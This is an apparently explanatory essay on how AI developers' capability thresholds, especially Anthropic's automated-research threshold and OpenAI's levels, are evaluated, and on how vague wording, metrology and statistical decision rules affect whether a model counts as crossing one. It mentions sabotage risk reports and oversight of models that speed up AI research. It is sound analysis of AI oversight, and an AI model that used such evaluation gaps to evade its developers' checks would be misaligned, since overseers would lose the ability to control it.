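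The four-week figure implies that a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024. The length of a generation depends on whether it ends when training does, when the company announces the model or when customers can use it. An evaluator also has to decide which later improvements are as large as the step from o1 to o3, which again requires choosing an index. But because the comparison with 2024 is fixed, OpenAI doesn't have to estimate how fast progress would now be without AI, as Anthropic does. It only has to show that the model is "causing" the improvement.

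The speed test doesn't match the phrase it is supposed to define. Human researchers with excellent AI assistants might work five times as fast, and OpenAI would count their research as "fully automated" even though people were still directing it. A company could also automate all of its research but progress at only three times the 2024 pace because it didn't have enough chips. OpenAI's definition covers that case only if the automated researcher also counts as superhuman.

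OpenAI's numbers can't be compared with Anthropic's at a glance. In Anthropic's example, doubling the rate multiplies effective scale by 81 in a year. Five times the rate would multiply it by 9⁵, or about 59,000. A company could therefore pass Anthropic's limit and remain far below OpenAI's Critical level. OpenAI is supposed to halt development at that level, while the High level requires only stronger security controls.

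### Anthropic's determinations

Anthropic was already finding the older threshold, which concerned the work of an entry-level researcher, hard to apply. On 10 February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but wrote that confidently ruling it out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic had foreseen this difficulty with the previous model, Opus 4.5, and had promised to publish a sabotage risk report for every later model that was clearly more capable, whether or not it had crossed the threshold.

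Two weeks later the new policy replaced the threshold. In its first Risk Report under that policy, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion and expected Anthropic to revise the report.

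The next Risk Report, in August, covered models up to 15 July. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, but that it did not yet believe the pace had doubled. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the report's estimate that progress had accelerated "by less than a factor of 2". Anthropic was fairly confident that AI had not caused the 2025 speed-up, but thought AI was a key factor in sustaining the faster pace.

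METR saw the private version of the report and calculated that Anthropic's own figures implied a factor of 1.97. Anthropic's statement was therefore accurate, but few readers would have guessed how close the factor was to two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but found it "plausible" that they had crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it. The disagreement isn't surprising, because no available method could distinguish 1.97 from 2.

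Estimates continued to change in the autumn. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz cites an estimate of at least 1.5 from the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 and one of about 1.7 from a later card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5. As late as 2 November, Anthropic stated in its investor prospectus that it had not designated any current model, which would include Opus 5.5, as exceeding the threshold.

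METR published its own estimate on 5 November. It used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025, index scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that capabilities on well-defined tasks were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

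The rise from 1.7 to 1.9 came from adding new models that Anthropic had not released. The policy also leaves open whether "aggregate capabilities" refers to the models that customers use or to all the models inside the company. Mowshowitz thinks one could argue that public models alone show a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change in the rate. Including internal models seems to suit a threshold about research better, because Anthropic's researchers use them.

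METR also estimated, again with high uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. It ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but that METR did not think these factors could explain why it had lasted.

An 80 per cent share is "substantial" on any ordinary reading, but it complicates the comparison with expected progress. If a fifth of the acceleration would have happened without AI, progress would have run at about 1.18 times its earlier rate anyway (1 + 0.2 × 0.9). The observed rate, 1.9 times the earlier one, is only about 1.6 times that. Anthropic's two comparisons therefore give factors of 1.9 and 1.6, and both have to reach two.

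| What has to double | Estimate, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Staff productivity, by their own account (the reading Anthropic rejected) | about 12 times |
| Growth of the capability index, compared with its rate before October 2025 | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, without the newest unreleased models | about 1.7 times |
| Growth of the index, compared with the expected rate without AI | about 1.6 times, if METR's 80 per cent is right |

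Anthropic's clarification in April removed by far the largest gap in this table. The remaining readings give estimates from 1.6 to 1.9, a narrower range than the statistical interval for the 1.9 alone. METR's warnings about the index apply to all of these estimates. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate real progress. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look faster by comparison.

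People who accept METR's figures still draw different conclusions from them. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the investigation as her colleagues' work, read their report and Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed the threshold. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed with many of the findings. He wrote in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that AI was speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

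In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On 10 November it told investors in a filing that the company had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card concerns one model and the filing concerns the direction of the company's research.

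The word "expect" in the policy makes this possible. It is useful because benchmark scores rise only after researchers have built the better model, so a company that waits for them will recognise an acceleration late. Anthropic admitted in its filings that this had already happened to it. But "expect" sets no time limit, so a company could expect progress to double within weeks or within several years. As Zinner notes, the filing omits the timing, the size of the expected speed-up and the models expected to cause it.

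METR's report doesn't give outsiders the missing information, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, including its forecasts for future models. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He also promised a report on where Anthropic stood in relation to its policy.

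Anthropic's obligations can depend on whether a model or the company is judged to have met the threshold. Its policy requires a full external review of any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that crosses the AI research threshold. On 10 November the company had met the threshold but had not named a model that had, so on a literal reading the review requirement might not yet apply. A separate commitment, to delay development if Anthropic has a clear lead and cannot show that catastrophic risk is contained, also covers highly capable models that the company "will imminently develop", so it could apply earlier, depending on how soon Anthropic expects those models.

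## Whether a vaguely worded threshold has a true value

Developers usually describe their doubt about a threshold as doubt about a fact. OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level, and Anthropic was not fully confident that Mythos 5 had crossed the threshold for novices. Both statements make sense if a model either has or hasn't crossed the threshold and the company lacks the evidence to tell. But the wording may be too vague to determine whether some models have crossed it. No trial could show that such a model had crossed the threshold, because there would be no fact to discover.

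### Four defects of wording

Whether there is such a gap depends on what is wrong with the wording. *A taxonomy and treatment of uncertainty for ecology and conservation biology* (Regan, Colyvan and Burgman, 2002) separates uncertainty about the world from uncertainty that comes from language, including ecological terms such as "endangered", and divides linguistic uncertainty into several kinds. Four of these kinds are common in capability thresholds.

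A word is ambiguous when it has several distinct meanings and the reader can't tell which one the writer intended. Anthropic's phrase "significantly help" could mean help that a trial can distinguish from chance, or help that is large. Anthropic could remove the ambiguity by stating which it means.

A statement can also be more general than its reader needs, which Regan and colleagues call underspecificity. OpenAI's High level, for example, has no time limit. A limit such as "within a year" would be easy to add.

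Context dependence arises because readers compare things with different groups. Staff at a virology institute might take a "basic" technical background to mean a master's degree, while the general public might take it to mean a school biology course. Naming the comparison group removes this ambiguity.

A threshold can still be vague after its writer has done all of that. Suppose OpenAI defined "meaningful" as a large ratio between biology graduates' success rate at a named task with the model and their success rate with 2021 tools, with ten attempts each. A ratio of 1.01 would clearly not be meaningful, and a ratio of 20 clearly would be. But people who knew the ratio was exactly 1.8, and agreed on every other part of the definition, might still hesitate over whether it was meaningful. A word is vague when it has borderline cases like this one.

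The taxonomy's fifth kind covers theoretical terms such as "species" whose past use doesn't settle how scientists should apply them to new discoveries. "Capability" may be such a term, since people first applied it to systems much simpler than today's.

Metrologists developed the idea of definitional uncertainty for definitions that leave out a detail. If a drawing omits the direction in which to measure a shaft's diameter, each direction still gives a definite value, and the possible values have definite limits of 9.996 and 10.004 mm. The idea extends easily to ambiguous definitions, because an analyst can calculate a result for each meaning, as the courier did with and without the padding. It also extends to context-dependent definitions once the analyst has listed the contexts.

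Vagueness fits less well, partly because the list of readings has no clear end. If 1.5 is a defensible limit for "meaningful", then 1.49 presumably is too, and it is hard to see where the defensible limits stop. "Defensible" also has borderline cases, which philosophers call higher-order vagueness. More detail doesn't necessarily help. OpenAI could replace "meaningful" with "substantially more than minor" and leave just as many borderline cases. A number would remove them, but it may not be a missing detail, since the people who wrote "meaningful" may never have had one in mind. The customer who ordered the shaft, by contrast, probably had a use in mind that determined which diameter mattered.

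Physical quantities are slightly vague too. Nothing determines exactly which surface atoms belong to a steel shaft, but the choice changes the diameter by perhaps a few millionths of a millimetre, so engineers can ignore it. The borderline region for "meaningful", however, may include most of the results that matter. The trials have produced ratios of 1.42, 2.53 and about 3.6. These measure different things, but reasonable people could hesitate over whether each one is meaningful.

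In a 1990 book on uncertainty, Morgan and Henrion wrote that linguistic imprecision is "usually relatively easy to remove with a bit of clear thinking". Fourcultures' *Being Vague about Risk Assessment*, a blog post that takes the quotation from a paper by Colyvan, treats the remark as wildly optimistic. The remark is about right when a threshold lacks a time limit, but clear thinking alone won't produce a cutoff for "meaningful" if the word's meaning doesn't include one.

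### The sorites argument

An ancient Greek puzzle shows how much trouble borderline cases can cause. One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding one grain never turns something that isn't a heap into a heap, so there are no heaps. Philosophers call this a sorites argument, from the Greek word for heap. It works equally well for uplift, measured here as a ratio of success rates:

1. An uplift of 1.01 is not meaningful.
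2. If some uplift is not meaningful, an uplift 0.01 higher is not meaningful either.
3. Therefore no uplift is meaningful, however large.

If 5 per cent of novices succeed without the model, raising the ratio of assisted to unassisted success by 0.01 means one more success among 2,000 novices. It is hard to believe that one more success could turn meaningless help into meaningful help. But 1,899 such steps raise the ratio from 1.01 to 20, at which point every novice succeeds with the model. Conversely, if 20 is meaningful and no reduction of 0.01 ever matters, then 1.01 is meaningful too.

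A developer that compares each model only with its predecessor can follow this argument's steps without noticing. Avoiding the conclusion requires rejecting the second premise or explaining how a long chain of acceptable steps can end in a falsehood.

In *Vagueness* (1994), Timothy Williamson argues that vague words have sharp boundaries, though nobody can know where they are. On his view, some exact ratio, perhaps 1.83, is the smallest that counts as meaningful uplift. His main argument is that it is contradictory to call a borderline claim neither true nor false. The claim that a ratio of 1.8 is meaningful is true if the ratio is meaningful and false if it isn't. If the claim were neither true nor false, the ratio would have to be both not meaningful and not "not meaningful".

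Williamson explains the ignorance with what he calls a margin for error. How people use a word fixes its boundary, and if they had used "meaningful" very slightly differently, the boundary might have been 1.84 instead of 1.83. Nobody could detect so small a difference in usage, so a person who believed the boundary was 1.83 would be right only by luck, which isn't enough for knowledge.

Critics find it hard to see how people's usage could set the threshold at an uplift ratio of exactly 1.83 when people hesitate over a range of cases. Williamson answers that meaning may depend on use in a way too complicated for anyone to trace. This is easier to accept for "heap", which people have used for centuries, than for "meaningful counterfactual assistance", a phrase that few people have applied to a model. The individual words are old, but their past use has little to do with uplift ratios.

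Kit Fine's *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975) explains vagueness without a hidden boundary. On this account, a sentence is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its vague words precise, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. If the acceptable limits for "meaningful" run from 1.5 to 3, a ratio of 4 is meaningful, a ratio of 1.2 is not, and the claim that a ratio of 2.2 is meaningful is neither true nor false. The second premise is false because some step crosses the limit wherever it is set in that range.

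Fine's theory keeps the logical connections between borderline cases. "If 2.2 is meaningful, so is 2.3" is true on every acceptable limit, even though neither half is true by itself. The theory also resembles calculating a result under each reading. A developer that shows its model is below the threshold on every reading has done what the theory requires.

The main objection is that Fine has to accept the sentence "some step of 0.01 makes the difference" as true, while denying that any particular step does. Many people think a claim that something exists can be true only if some example makes it true. Fine compares the sentence to "either 2.2 is meaningful or it isn't", which is also true without either half being true, but someone who found the first result odd may find this just as odd. The range from 1.5 to 3 also has borderline cases. Fine recognised this problem and extended the theory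 to cover it, which made the theory much more complicated.

Truth may instead come in degrees. In *The Logic of Inexact Concepts* (1969), Joseph Goguen allowed a statement any degree of truth from 0 (completely false) to 1 (completely true). Each step in the sorites argument is then nearly true, but Goguen multiplies the degrees along the chain, so the small shortfalls accumulate. If every step were true to degree 0.998, the conclusion after 1,899 steps would be true only to degree 0.998¹⁸⁹⁹, or about 0.02. That explains why persuasive steps can lead to an absurd conclusion.

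Degrees of truth also suit capability thresholds, because the danger from a model presumably rises gradually with uplift. But combining statements causes problems. If it is half true that 2.2 is meaningful, it is also half true that it isn't. The most common rule gives "A and B" the lower of the two degrees, so "2.2 is meaningful and not meaningful" would be half true. Multiplying the degrees makes it a quarter true, which is still too high for a contradiction. Fine had already raised a similar objection with a blob of colour on the border between pink and red. An exact degree may also be as hard to justify as an exact boundary, since nothing in the use of "meaningful" seems to make 2.2 meaningful to degree 0.62 rather than 0.63.

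### A boundary that somebody chooses

All three theories treat "meaningful" mainly as a description. In a safety policy, the word also marks the point at which the developer must do more to protect people, and where that point lies depends on how much risk is acceptable. On a fourth view, people therefore have to choose the boundary. A courier might similarly set a parcel limit of 20 kilograms after finding out how much its staff can lift, and nobody would ask whether that is the true limit.

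Conservationists draw boundaries in this way. The International Union for Conservation of Nature can list a species as critically endangered if fewer than 50 mature individuals remain. The organisation needed a line, and research on extinction helped it choose a sensible one, though nothing special happens in nature between 49 and 50. Anthropic's limits of 2.8 times and five times for its planning trial look like similar choices.

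*Acceptable Risk* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 1981) adds that people accept options rather than isolated risks, and compare each option's risks and benefits with those of the alternatives. The same uplift might then be acceptable in a model that greatly speeds up vaccine research but not in one that offers little benefit. If so, a single limit for all models would be a simplification, although a useful one for a company that wants to commit itself in advance.

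Delia Graff Fara's *Shifting Sands* (2000) partly agrees with this view but still offers a theory of meaning. Fara analyses "tall" as "significantly taller than is typical", and argues that what counts as significant depends on people's interests. A height difference that matters to a tailor may not matter to a basketball coach. Similarly, a weapons inspector and a pharmaceutical company could draw the boundary of "significantly help" in different places without either misunderstanding the phrase.

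One objection to letting the developer choose the boundary is that it might choose after seeing the results. If it could move the limit whenever a model approached it, the limit would not restrain the developer. Ordinary meaning also limits the choice. A company that said a twentyfold increase in successful weapon-makers was not "meaningful" would be misusing the word, whatever its tolerance for risk. The developer is free to choose only among the borderline cases, so this view combines well with Fine's, with the developer choosing from the limits Fine counts as acceptable.

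This combination seems the most plausible account of words like "meaningful", because it explains why two well-informed people could agree that a model raises the success rate 2.2 times and still disagree about the threshold, without either having overlooked anything. It is less convincing for words such as "novice" and "create", which help to define the measurand. Somebody still has to make those words precise, but their definitions are meant to describe the people and events that matter for an attack, so, unlike a cautious attitude to risk, they can be inaccurate.

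### Metrologists' disagreement over "the" value

Metrologists disagree about the closely related question of whether a quantity has one true value when its definition is incomplete. The third edition of the *International Vocabulary of Metrology* allows several true values because, as Welty and colleagues summarise its approach, a definition always lacks some detail. On this view, a shaft whose diameter is defined without a direction of measurement has a set of true diameters. The vocabulary still allows the term "essentially unique" true value when the definitional uncertainty is negligible compared with the other components of the measurement uncertainty.

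This is close to Fine's theory. "The shaft is more than 9.99 mm wide" is true for every diameter in the set, but "the shaft is more than 10 mm wide" is true for only some of them.

The proposal to define measurement uncertainty as doubt implies a single value, whereas the existing definition, which dates from the 1993 *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*, describes a spread of values. Possolo (2025), in *Measurement uncertainty redefined*, traces the newer wording to his own 2015 guide for the American standards institute NIST, which defined uncertainty as the doubt about the "true value" that remains after a measurement. A 1999 British guide had described it similarly. By 2022 the JCGM working group responsible for the *Guide* had adopted the wording as its position, according to a conference presentation by INRiM (2022), the Italian metrology institute. The new introduction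 to the *Guide* used it in 2023.

The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) hosted a webinar on the proposal on 2 July 2025. By then its supporters had dropped the word "true" as redundant but deliberately kept the definite article in "the value". In his webinar slides, *Measurement uncertainty*, Bich (2025) explained that the true value is unique in estimation theory, the branch of statistics that laboratories use to process their data. He acknowledged that uniqueness was controversial.

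Bich wanted a definition that separated the concept of uncertainty from the numbers that express it. Laboratories would still report standard deviations and intervals as before. He also thought the definition would extend easily to categories, including classifications by AI systems. "Crossed" and "not crossed" are categories, so a metrologist could apply the definition to doubt about whether a model has crossed a threshold, provided that the model belongs to one category or the other.

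BIPM's *Webinar explores future definition of 'measurement uncertainty'* (2025) reported more than 2,000 participants across Zoom, YouTube and LinkedIn, while JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), the minutes of a January meeting, gives about 900. The figures may cover different platforms. About 450 people answered two poll questions. Two-thirds favoured the new definition, but half wanted more justification before forming an opinion. If everyone answered both questions, at least a sixth favoured the definition while saying they couldn't yet judge it.

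In December, six members of the working group responsible for the vocabulary published their objections in *What is measurement uncertainty?* (Mari, Brown and colleagues, 2025). They complained that the proposal turns uncertainty from a mathematical entity into a psychological one, and asked whether laboratories would now list their doubts for a psychologist to analyse. This is a little unfair to Bich, who wanted laboratories to keep the same numbers. The six also objected that a definition based on the true value is harder to use, because laboratories know the values they measure and report but generally don't know the true value.

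Mari and colleagues' remaining objection, which bears directly on vague thresholds, is that "the value of the measurand" presupposes exactly one value, so the definition covers only quantities with no definitional uncertainty. The shaft would fall outside it, even though the inspectors' results differ and somebody has to report by how much. Mari and colleagues would keep defining uncertainty as a mathematical description of the spread of values that people can reasonably attribute to the measurand. They deliberately took no position on whether true values exist or when they are unique.

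Bich partly answered this in his slides by citing a clause of the *Guide* under which a phenomenon that consists of a distribution of values, or depends on something such as time, needs a set of measurands to describe it. The shaft would then have a separate diameter for each direction, each with one value. Mari and colleagues replied in general terms that it is usually inappropriate to redefine a quantity just to give it a unique value, and that metrologists should adapt their tools to the quantities people actually measure. Possolo's article came out before theirs, and supporters of the proposal don't seem to have published a reply since.

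Bich's approach would work for much of what capability thresholds leave unspecified. An evaluator could report the uplift for each time limit and baseline in a table, and every entry would have a single value. But the table wouldn't specify how much uplift is "meaningful". She could add a column for each possible cutoff, but she would then be listing ways to make the word precise, as Fine does, and nothing in the table would make one of them correct.

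Mari and colleagues write that a chosen value can estimate a true value but can't be one, "because truth is given, not chosen". Their remark is about measured values, but it also fits the fourth view of thresholds. If a company picks 2 as the limit for "meaningful", it hasn't estimated a limit that was already there. They similarly treat the meaning of "measurement uncertainty", their own subject, as something to decide within the rules of good terminology.

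The proposal has stalled for now. Before the webinar, JCGM had announced that its two working groups agreed on the new definition, but in January 2026 it recorded that they had agreed on ten related entries and not on this one. A majority in a poll wasn't enough to adopt it, because the vocabulary depends on consensus. Mari explains in *Evolution of 30 years of the International Vocabulary of Metrology (VIM)* that consensus requires the absence of sustained opposition from any important group, but not unanimity.

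The draft fourth edition therefore keeps the old definition. JCGM decided to leave any substantive comments from the vote on that draft for a later edition, so the new definition is very unlikely to enter this one. To accommodate people with different views of true values, the draft published by ISO/IEC also defines terms such as "measurement error" more broadly, by comparison with a reference value, which may or may not be a true value. The result of the vote does not appear to be public, and BIPM (2026) lists a meeting of the vocabulary group for 7 to 11 December. Until JCGM settles the matter, its 2023 introduction to the *Guide* and its vocabulary give incompatible definitions of the field's central term.

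### Putting a probability on "the threshold is crossed"

The choice between these positions affects what a developer means by a probability that its model has crossed a threshold. Suppose a developer has run a trial and believes there is a 70 per cent chance that the model's uplift ratio exceeds 1.5, a 40 per cent chance that it exceeds 2 and a 10 per cent chance that it exceeds 3. For simplicity, this example treats 1.5, 2 and 3 as the only acceptable limits for "meaningful".

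| View of the boundary | After the trial | If a perfect trial then finds a ratio of 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp but unknowable | 40% chance that the threshold is crossed | 67% chance |
| Truth on every acceptable limit | 10% chance of "crossed", 30% of "not crossed", 60% of neither | Neither |
| Truth by degrees | Expected degree of truth 0.40 | True to degree 0.67 |
| Chosen | 70%, 40% or 10%, depending on the choice | Crossed if the limit is 1.5 or 2, not crossed if it is 3 |

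Under Williamson's theory, the threshold has a definite limit, so the probability that a model has crossed it expresses ordinary ignorance of a fact. With equal weight on the three possible limits, that probability is 40 per cent, the average of 70, 40 and 10. But nobody can ever learn where the limit is, so no evidence could show that equal weights were wrong. Even if a perfect measurement put the uplift at 2.2, the developer would still assign a probability of 67 per cent, because 2.2 exceeds two of the three limits.

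Under Fine's theory, the statement "the threshold is crossed" is true if the ratio exceeds every acceptable limit, which has a 10 per cent chance, and false if it exceeds none, which has a 30 per cent chance. In the remaining 60 per cent of cases it is neither, and a developer that announced a crossing would have raised neither a false alarm nor a correct one. The theory therefore doesn't give a single probability that the threshold is crossed, but someone who wanted one could give a range from 10 to 70 per cent. More participants would narrow the range if the ratio turned out to be above 3 or below 1.5, but would widen it to 0 to 100 per cent if the ratio turned out to be 2.2.

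The figures for degrees of truth match Williamson's because the example counts a ratio as meaningful to the degree that it exceeds the acceptable limits, so a ratio that exceeds one limit out of three is meaningful to degree one-third. But someone who assigns a 67 per cent chance to a crossing thinks that the threshold may well not be crossed, whereas someone who thinks it is crossed to degree 0.67 has no doubt left and might install two-thirds of the safeguards, if they could be divided that way.

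If the boundary is a choice, the only probability anyone can report before the developer makes it is a forecast of what the developer will decide. After that, the probability can be calculated with ordinary statistics. A developer that chose a limit of 2 would report a 40 per cent chance, and a perfect trial would settle the question.

Colyvan, in the 2008 paper that Fourcultures quotes, goes further, arguing that classical logic, in which every statement is either true or false, can't be defended for vague words, and that treating uncertainty about them adequately requires methods other than probability. He challenges the common use of a theorem by the physicist Richard Cox to argue that any coherent measure of uncertainty must follow the rules of probability. The theorem assumes classical logic, so it doesn't apply where that logic fails.

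Williamson would reject Colyvan's premise, since his theory is meant to defend classical logic for vague words. But his theory is little help to a developer that has to act, because it allows a single probability without supplying the weights needed to calculate it. Two companies with the same trial results could report 65 and 15 per cent by giving more weight to lower or higher limits, and no outsider could tell which was closer to the truth. The 70, 40 and 10 per cent for the separate limits could be checked, because those figures depend only on the trial.

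## Whether statistical decision rules make sense before the quantity is defined

A developer with probabilities like these still has to decide whether to install safeguards. It could adopt a decision rule, such as "announce a crossing only if its probability is at least 95 per cent", which limits how often chance in the data leads to a wrong verdict. But if the wording of a threshold leaves both the measurand and the limit open, it is unclear what would make a verdict wrong, and therefore what the rule's error rate refers to.

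### What a decision rule requires

Metrologists have a standard guide to decision rules, JCGM 106, from the committee that publishes the *International Vocabulary of Metrology*. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012) reproduces it. The guide covers conformity assessment (deciding whether an item meets a stated requirement) when the decision is based on a measurement.

One of its examples is a metal soft-drink container that must withstand at least 490 kilopascals (kPa) of pressure. A technician bursts one with pressurised water and estimates its strength at 509.7 kPa, with a standard uncertainty of 8.6 kPa. The estimate is 2.3 standard uncertainties above the limit, so if the uncertainty follows a normal distribution, there is a 99 per cent probability that the container met the requirement. A manufacturer that wanted a probability of at least 95 per cent would accept a container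 only if its measured strength was at least about 504 kPa, which is 1.64 standard uncertainties above the limit. In the guide, the gap between 490 and 504 kPa is called a guard band.

The rule can fail in two ways. The guide uses "consumer's risk" for the chance of accepting an item that doesn't conform and "producer's risk" for the chance of rejecting one that does. A model below a capability threshold would be the conforming item, so the consumer's risk is the chance of clearing a dangerous model and the producer's risk is the chance of a false alarm. A wider guard band lowers the consumer's risk but raises the producer's risk, and reducing both requires a better measurement.

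OIML's guide applies only if the measurand is defined in enough detail for "an essentially unique true value" to represent it reasonably well, and if one or two limits have been specified. The guide treats these limits as fixed constants, and an item conforms if and only if its true value lies within them. The guide acknowledges that people who set limits for food safety or environmental protection may be unsure about the consequences of a wrong decision, but it keeps such doubts separate from measurement uncertainty. It treats the choice of limits as a business or policy decision.

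These conditions supply the first two premises of an argument against using decision rules on vague thresholds:

1. A decision rule limits the chance of a wrong verdict.
2. A verdict is wrong only relative to the true value of a measurand and a fixed limit.
3. A vaguely worded threshold fixes neither.
4. Therefore the rule's stated error rate has no definite meaning for that threshold.

The second premise fits the guide's formulas for the probability of conformity, which use a single value for each item, and its statement that an item either conforms or does not. Someone could still object that the guide's definition of a coverage interval mentions a "set of true quantity values", but the guide took that definition from the vocabulary, which allows a measurand to have several true values. The third premise is harder to assess because "essentially unique" is a matter of degree.

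### Three readings of one trial

Suppose a developer sets the limit at 2, meaning that a model crosses the threshold if it more than doubles novices' success rate, but doesn't define success. In the developer's trial, success could mean finishing a whole project, finishing a typical stage, or finishing a typical stage within a month. The estimated ratios of the success rate with the model to the rate without it are 1.5, 2.1 and 2.8, respectively, each with a standard error of 0.4.

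The evaluator can turn these into probabilities by using flat priors, which treat every value of the uplift as equally plausible before the trial. OIML's guide allows something close to this when people know little about an item in advance. The probability that the uplift exceeds 2 is then Φ((estimate − 2)/0.4), where Φ(*z*) is the share of a normal distribution below the point *z* standard deviations above its mean.

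| What counts as success | Estimated uplift | Probability that it exceeds 2 | The same, with four times the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing the whole project | 1.5 | 11% | 0.6% |
| Finishing a typical stage | 2.1 | 60% | 69% |
| Finishing a typical stage within a month | 2.8 | 98% | over 99.9% |
| Average, with equal weights | | 56% | 57% |

The last column assumes that the estimates stay the same and the standard errors halve to 0.2. The extra data makes the evaluator almost certain about the first and third readings, in opposite directions. But if she averages the three probabilities to get an overall chance that the model has crossed the threshold, the result hardly changes.

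With unlimited data, the probabilities would tend to 0, 100 and 100 per cent, and their average to about 67 per cent. The evaluator would then know which readings put the model above the limit, so the remaining doubt would come entirely from the weights they gave the readings.

In the same example, suppose the evaluator wants at most a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, so she announces a crossing only if her estimate is at least 2 + 1.64 × 0.4, or about 2.66. She applies this rule to the third reading, but the company's safety panel meant the first. For simplicity, suppose the true uplift is exactly 1.5 on the first reading and exactly 2.8 on the third.

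On the panel's reading, the model is below the limit, so any announcement is a false alarm. The evaluator will still make one about 64 per cent of the time, because an estimate centred on 2.8 comes out above her cut-off of 2.66 that often. If she runs a trial four times as large, her cut-off falls to 2.33 and she will raise a false alarm 99 per cent of the time. But if the panel had meant the third reading, all of those announcements would have been correct. She has made no statistical mistake in either case, and her 5 per cent false-alarm rate is accurate for the reading she used.

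Leaving the limit open as well widens the range further. If "meaningful" could mean a ratio above 1.5, 2 or 3, the original trial gives nine probabilities, from about 0.01 per cent (the first reading with a limit of 3) to 99.9 per cent (the third with a limit of 1.5).

Statistical decision rules can be useful even when the meaning of a threshold is unresolved. A rule published before the trial stops the developer from moving the cut-off afterwards, and ensures that luck in recruiting participants seldom changes the verdict on the chosen reading of the threshold. But the rule limits errors about the quantity the evaluator chose, so it limits errors about the threshold only if that is the quantity the threshold refers to.

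### When the readings agree

Every measurand has some definitional uncertainty, so nobody could use a decision rule that required there to be none. The strength of the soft drink container probably depends a little on the temperature of the water and how quickly the pressure rises. If different choices of temperature and rate shifted the result by 1 kPa, a container that measured 20 kPa above the limit would still pass under each of them.

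The same is true of AI models that are far from a threshold. If the three readings gave uplifts of 5, 6.5 and 8, with the same standard error of 0.4, even the lowest would be more than seven standard errors above 2. It would also be well above 3, so doubt about the limit wouldn't matter. A model with uplifts of 1.02, 1.05 and 1.1, each with a standard error of 0.1, would be clearly below a limit of 2 on every reading. The third premise should therefore be that the wording doesn't define the measurand and the limit precisely enough for the model in question. In this weaker form, the argument applies only when the model is above the limit on some readings and below it on others, or when the data can't rule that out.

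Developers have judged some models to be outside this region. For example, the weapons threshold, though vague, was adequate for Anthropic's decision to release Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its ordinary safeguards after finding the model "sufficiently far below" the threshold.

However, models soon approach a threshold, and they may take several releases to pass it. Suppose each release raises uplift by 30 per cent on every reading, so the ratio of the highest reading to the lowest stays at 2.8 to 1.5. After the highest reading reaches 2, the lowest will take another ln(2.8/1.5)/ln 1.3 ≈ 2.4 releases to reach it. Until then, the verdict depends on which reading is used, however large the trials are. A developer is also most likely to consult its decision rule for those releases, since it can classify a plainly harmless model without one.

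### Ways round the argument

#### Counting the definition as another source of uncertainty

Metrologists already include definitional uncertainty in their calculations, so an evaluator might add it to the statistical uncertainty and apply her decision rule to the total. With equal weights, the three readings have a mean of 2.13 and a standard deviation of 0.53. Combining this standard deviation with the standard error of 0.4 gives √(0.4² + 0.53²), or about 0.66. An interval of twice that on either side of the mean runs from 0.8 to 3.5. The limit is well inside that interval, so she would report an inconclusive result.

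This is better than reporting 2.8 ± 0.8 and leaving out the other readings. It also resembles the random effects model that Dixson and colleagues used for line widths on chips. They found that as the methods improved and their stated uncertainties shrank, the unexplained disagreement between methods mattered relatively more. Similarly, the disagreement between the three readings of uplift matters relatively more as the trial gets larger.

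A random effects model assumes that the methods scatter around one underlying value, so adding methods should bring their average closer to it. Readings of a vague threshold, however, aren't attempts to measure one underlying meaning. If the evaluator thought of more readings, the average would change because the list had changed, and she would be no closer to knowing what the threshold meant.

The weights are still arbitrary. If she gave the first reading a tenth of the weight, the long-run probability of a crossing would rise from 67 to 90 per cent. With equal weights, a rule that requires 95 per cent confidence would never produce a decision on this model, because even with unlimited data the interval would run from 1.1 to 3.2.

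#### Reporting a verdict for each reading

The evaluator could avoid assigning weights to the readings by applying the rule to each one separately. If she requires 95 per cent confidence for either verdict, the original trial gives "crossed" on the third reading and leaves the other two undecided. With four times the data, the verdict on the first reading becomes "not crossed" and the second stays undecided. Each verdict has a definite error rate, and an outsider who prefers one reading can see the verdict for it.

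A developer usually has to either install a safeguard or leave it out, so someone still has to choose a row of the table. If the developer chooses after seeing the results, it can report whichever verdict suits it and truthfully add that the rule has a 5 per cent error rate.

Testing more readings also increases the chance that at least one verdict is wrong. Suppose an evaluator tests 20 readings, the true uplift is exactly at the limit on all of them, and the errors are independent. If each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. Readings of the same trial share participants, so their errors tend to occur together. The real figure would therefore be lower, but could still be well above 5 per cent.

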